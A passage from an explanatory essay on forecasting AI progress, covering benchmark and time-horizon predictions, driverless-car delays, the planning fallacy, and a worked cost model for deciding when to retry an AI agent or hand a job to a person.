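Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they overestimated some other things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they expected a score near 90% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that Bai used, partly because AI companies were working so hard on it. The best models only reached about 80%. Todd also expected the leading AI companies to earn more revenue in 2026 than they probably will.

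Todd's many examples are also less independent than they look. Most of the benchmarks depend on the same rate of progress, which increased in 2024. A forecaster who didn't anticipate that change would have guessed too low on nearly every question, and if progress had slowed instead, the same forecaster might have guessed too high on nearly all of them.

Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a reasonable prediction can look wrong. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the faster recent pace continued. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too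 conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

METR's November result of about 40 hours is between her two guesses and matches the upper end of her original range. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but her revision may have been a bigger mistake than her original forecast. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence for such a large change because its confidence interval was so wide.

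Driverless cars have repeatedly taken longer than their developers predicted. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in 2020, in part of one American city. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none on the road that year.

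A car that drives well in a demonstration may still be years away from carrying passengers, because driving requires extremely high reliability. Suppose an AI's error rate halves every seven months. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability then takes about 23 months, and each further tenfold cut in errors takes another 23. Most of the forecasts Todd scored are about tests that give credit for each correct answer and on which mistakes hurt nobody. AI will probably succeed earlier than forecast on work of that kind and later than forecast on work that resembles driving.

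### Why outsiders can err in either direction

Brin and Musk were predicting what their own companies would do, which is the situation the planning fallacy describes. Musk also had an interest in impressing investors, so his forecast may not have been an honest mistake. Todd found that AI company leaders do somewhat better. What they say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. That is a schedule overrun of up to 200%, which would be very bad for a railway project but is small compared with the error in a median guess of 2054.

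The planning fallacy is optimism about one's own plans, so it gives no reason to expect superforecasters to err in a particular direction when they predict next year's FrontierMath score. Outsiders have erred in both directions. Buehler's observers overestimated how long other students would take, the economists in METR's trial expected too much of AI, and Todd's superforecasters expected too little of it.

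The standard advice to take an outside view, predicting from the past record, can lead to underestimates when progress is speeding up. Over 18 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. If the doubling time had shortened from seven months to four, a forecast based on the long-run trend would be too low by a factor of nearly four.

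Every project in a field can also run late while the field as a whole moves faster than expected. Suppose ten laboratories each plan to reach some result in 12 months, and each takes 18. All ten have overrun by 50%, but outsiders who expected the result in three years were still too pessimistic. So the record of overruns is a good reason to doubt a company's own release date, but it is weak evidence that AI progress will be slow.

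### Estimating a job: retry or hand over?

A success rate of 50% is not enough to work out what a job will cost, because much depends on what happens after a failure. METR found that near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance on a new task is

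1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 50%.

After one failure, the task can't be one on which the agent always succeeds. Of every six tasks, the agent fails three at the first attempt: two that it always fails and one mixed one. Only the mixed one can succeed on a retry, and it does so half the time, so the chance is now

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%.

After a second failure it is 10%, and after a third about 6%.

Suppose a person would charge $200 to do the job and would certainly succeed. Another attempt by the agent is worthwhile if

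chance of success > cost of the attempt ÷ cost of the person.

At first, it makes sense to pay up to $100 for an attempt, including the cost of checking the result. After one failure the limit falls to $33, and after two it falls to $20.

The table shows the expected total cost if a manager allows a fixed number of attempts and then hands the job to the person. An attempt might cost $10 if a program can check it, and $50 if somebody has to spend half an hour reviewing it. The last column shows the cost a manager would expect if they wrongly assumed that every attempt had a 50% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures.

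| Attempts allowed | $10 per attempt | $50 per attempt | $50 per attempt, if every attempt had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 | $110 | $150 | $150 |
| 2 | $98 | $158 | $125 |
| 3 | $94 | $171 | $113 |
| 4 | $94 | $185 | $106 |

A few retries are worth the money when checking is automatic, but when a person has to check, the manager should hand the job over after one failure. A manager who assumed that attempts were independent would allow four of them and expect to pay $106, but would pay $185 on average.

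The person's price is also an estimate. If the job overruns it by 35%, which is about average for software projects, the person costs $270, and a second attempt is worth up to $45.

GPT-5 may be able to complete some of the tasks it "always" failed, because METR ran each task only about six times. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail six times in a row 53% of the time. Still, it would usually be better to change something before trying again, for example by using a different model, writing a fuller brief or dividing the job into smaller pieces.

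The same method works for a longer job. Suppose a manager can split the job into 20 pieces like the one above, and a person would do all 20 for $4,000. At $50 per attempt, the agent should try each piece once, for $1,000. About ten pieces will fail, and the person will finish those for $2,000, so the expected total is $3,000. A budget of $3,400 covers up to 12 failures, which will be enough 87% of the time if the failures are independent.

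But the pieces of one project share the same code and often the same unclear instructions, so they will probably tend to fail together, as delays on a construction project do. If all 20 fail, the total is $5,000, 25% more than the person alone would cost. Trying five pieces first would reveal much of this risk for $250. The estimate also leaves out the work of dividing the project and fitting the pieces together, which could be large.

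All of this assumes that someone notices the failures. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. If an unnoticed mistake costs $10,000 and the agent saves $200 each time it is used, it breaks even at a 98% success rate, even if the agent is free. An agent's reported confidence can't replace checking its work if it reports 73% confidence and succeeds 35% of the time.

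### Reference classes that go out of date

The natural source for the 50% in these calculations is a record of similar tasks. For roads and railways, the main difficulty is finding enough similar projects, while data on AI are plentiful but soon out of date. OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks between March and October 2026, so a manager who relied on the spring record in the autumn would have badly underestimated their chance of success.

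One remedy is to adjust the old record for progress. For example, an agent may have succeeded on half of a group of tasks six months ago. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since, and success rates fall with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, today's agents would succeed on about 72% of those tasks. If horizons have doubled every five months, as OpenAI's internal results suggest, the figure is 66%. The adjustment is useful for a large group of tasks but unreliable for a small one, because a new model may improve a lot at some kinds of work and hardly at all at others.

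To predict how a new model will perform, it is better to run old tasks again than to rely on earlier models' results. A company can give last year's tasks to this month's model in a few days, whereas nobody can rebuild 46 railways to see how they would go with modern methods. Running 50 tasks at $10 each would cost $500 and measure the success rate to within about 14 percentage points. The new model must not have seen the solutions, and the tasks should include those that earlier agents failed, because using only the ones they completed will give a rate that is much too high.

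The kind of work probably matters more than its length when choosing a reference class, as it did for OpenAI's agents. A manager with only a few similar cases could use a statistical model that also draws on data from other cases. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes a model that predicts success from features of a task, such as how easy the result is to verify and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. The model can predict results for tasks that no agent has tried and, to a more limited extent, for agents that haven't tried the task.

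When a new kind of job has no useful record, the best reference class is probably a small sample of the job itself, done by the model that will do the rest and checked by someone who knows what the result should look like.
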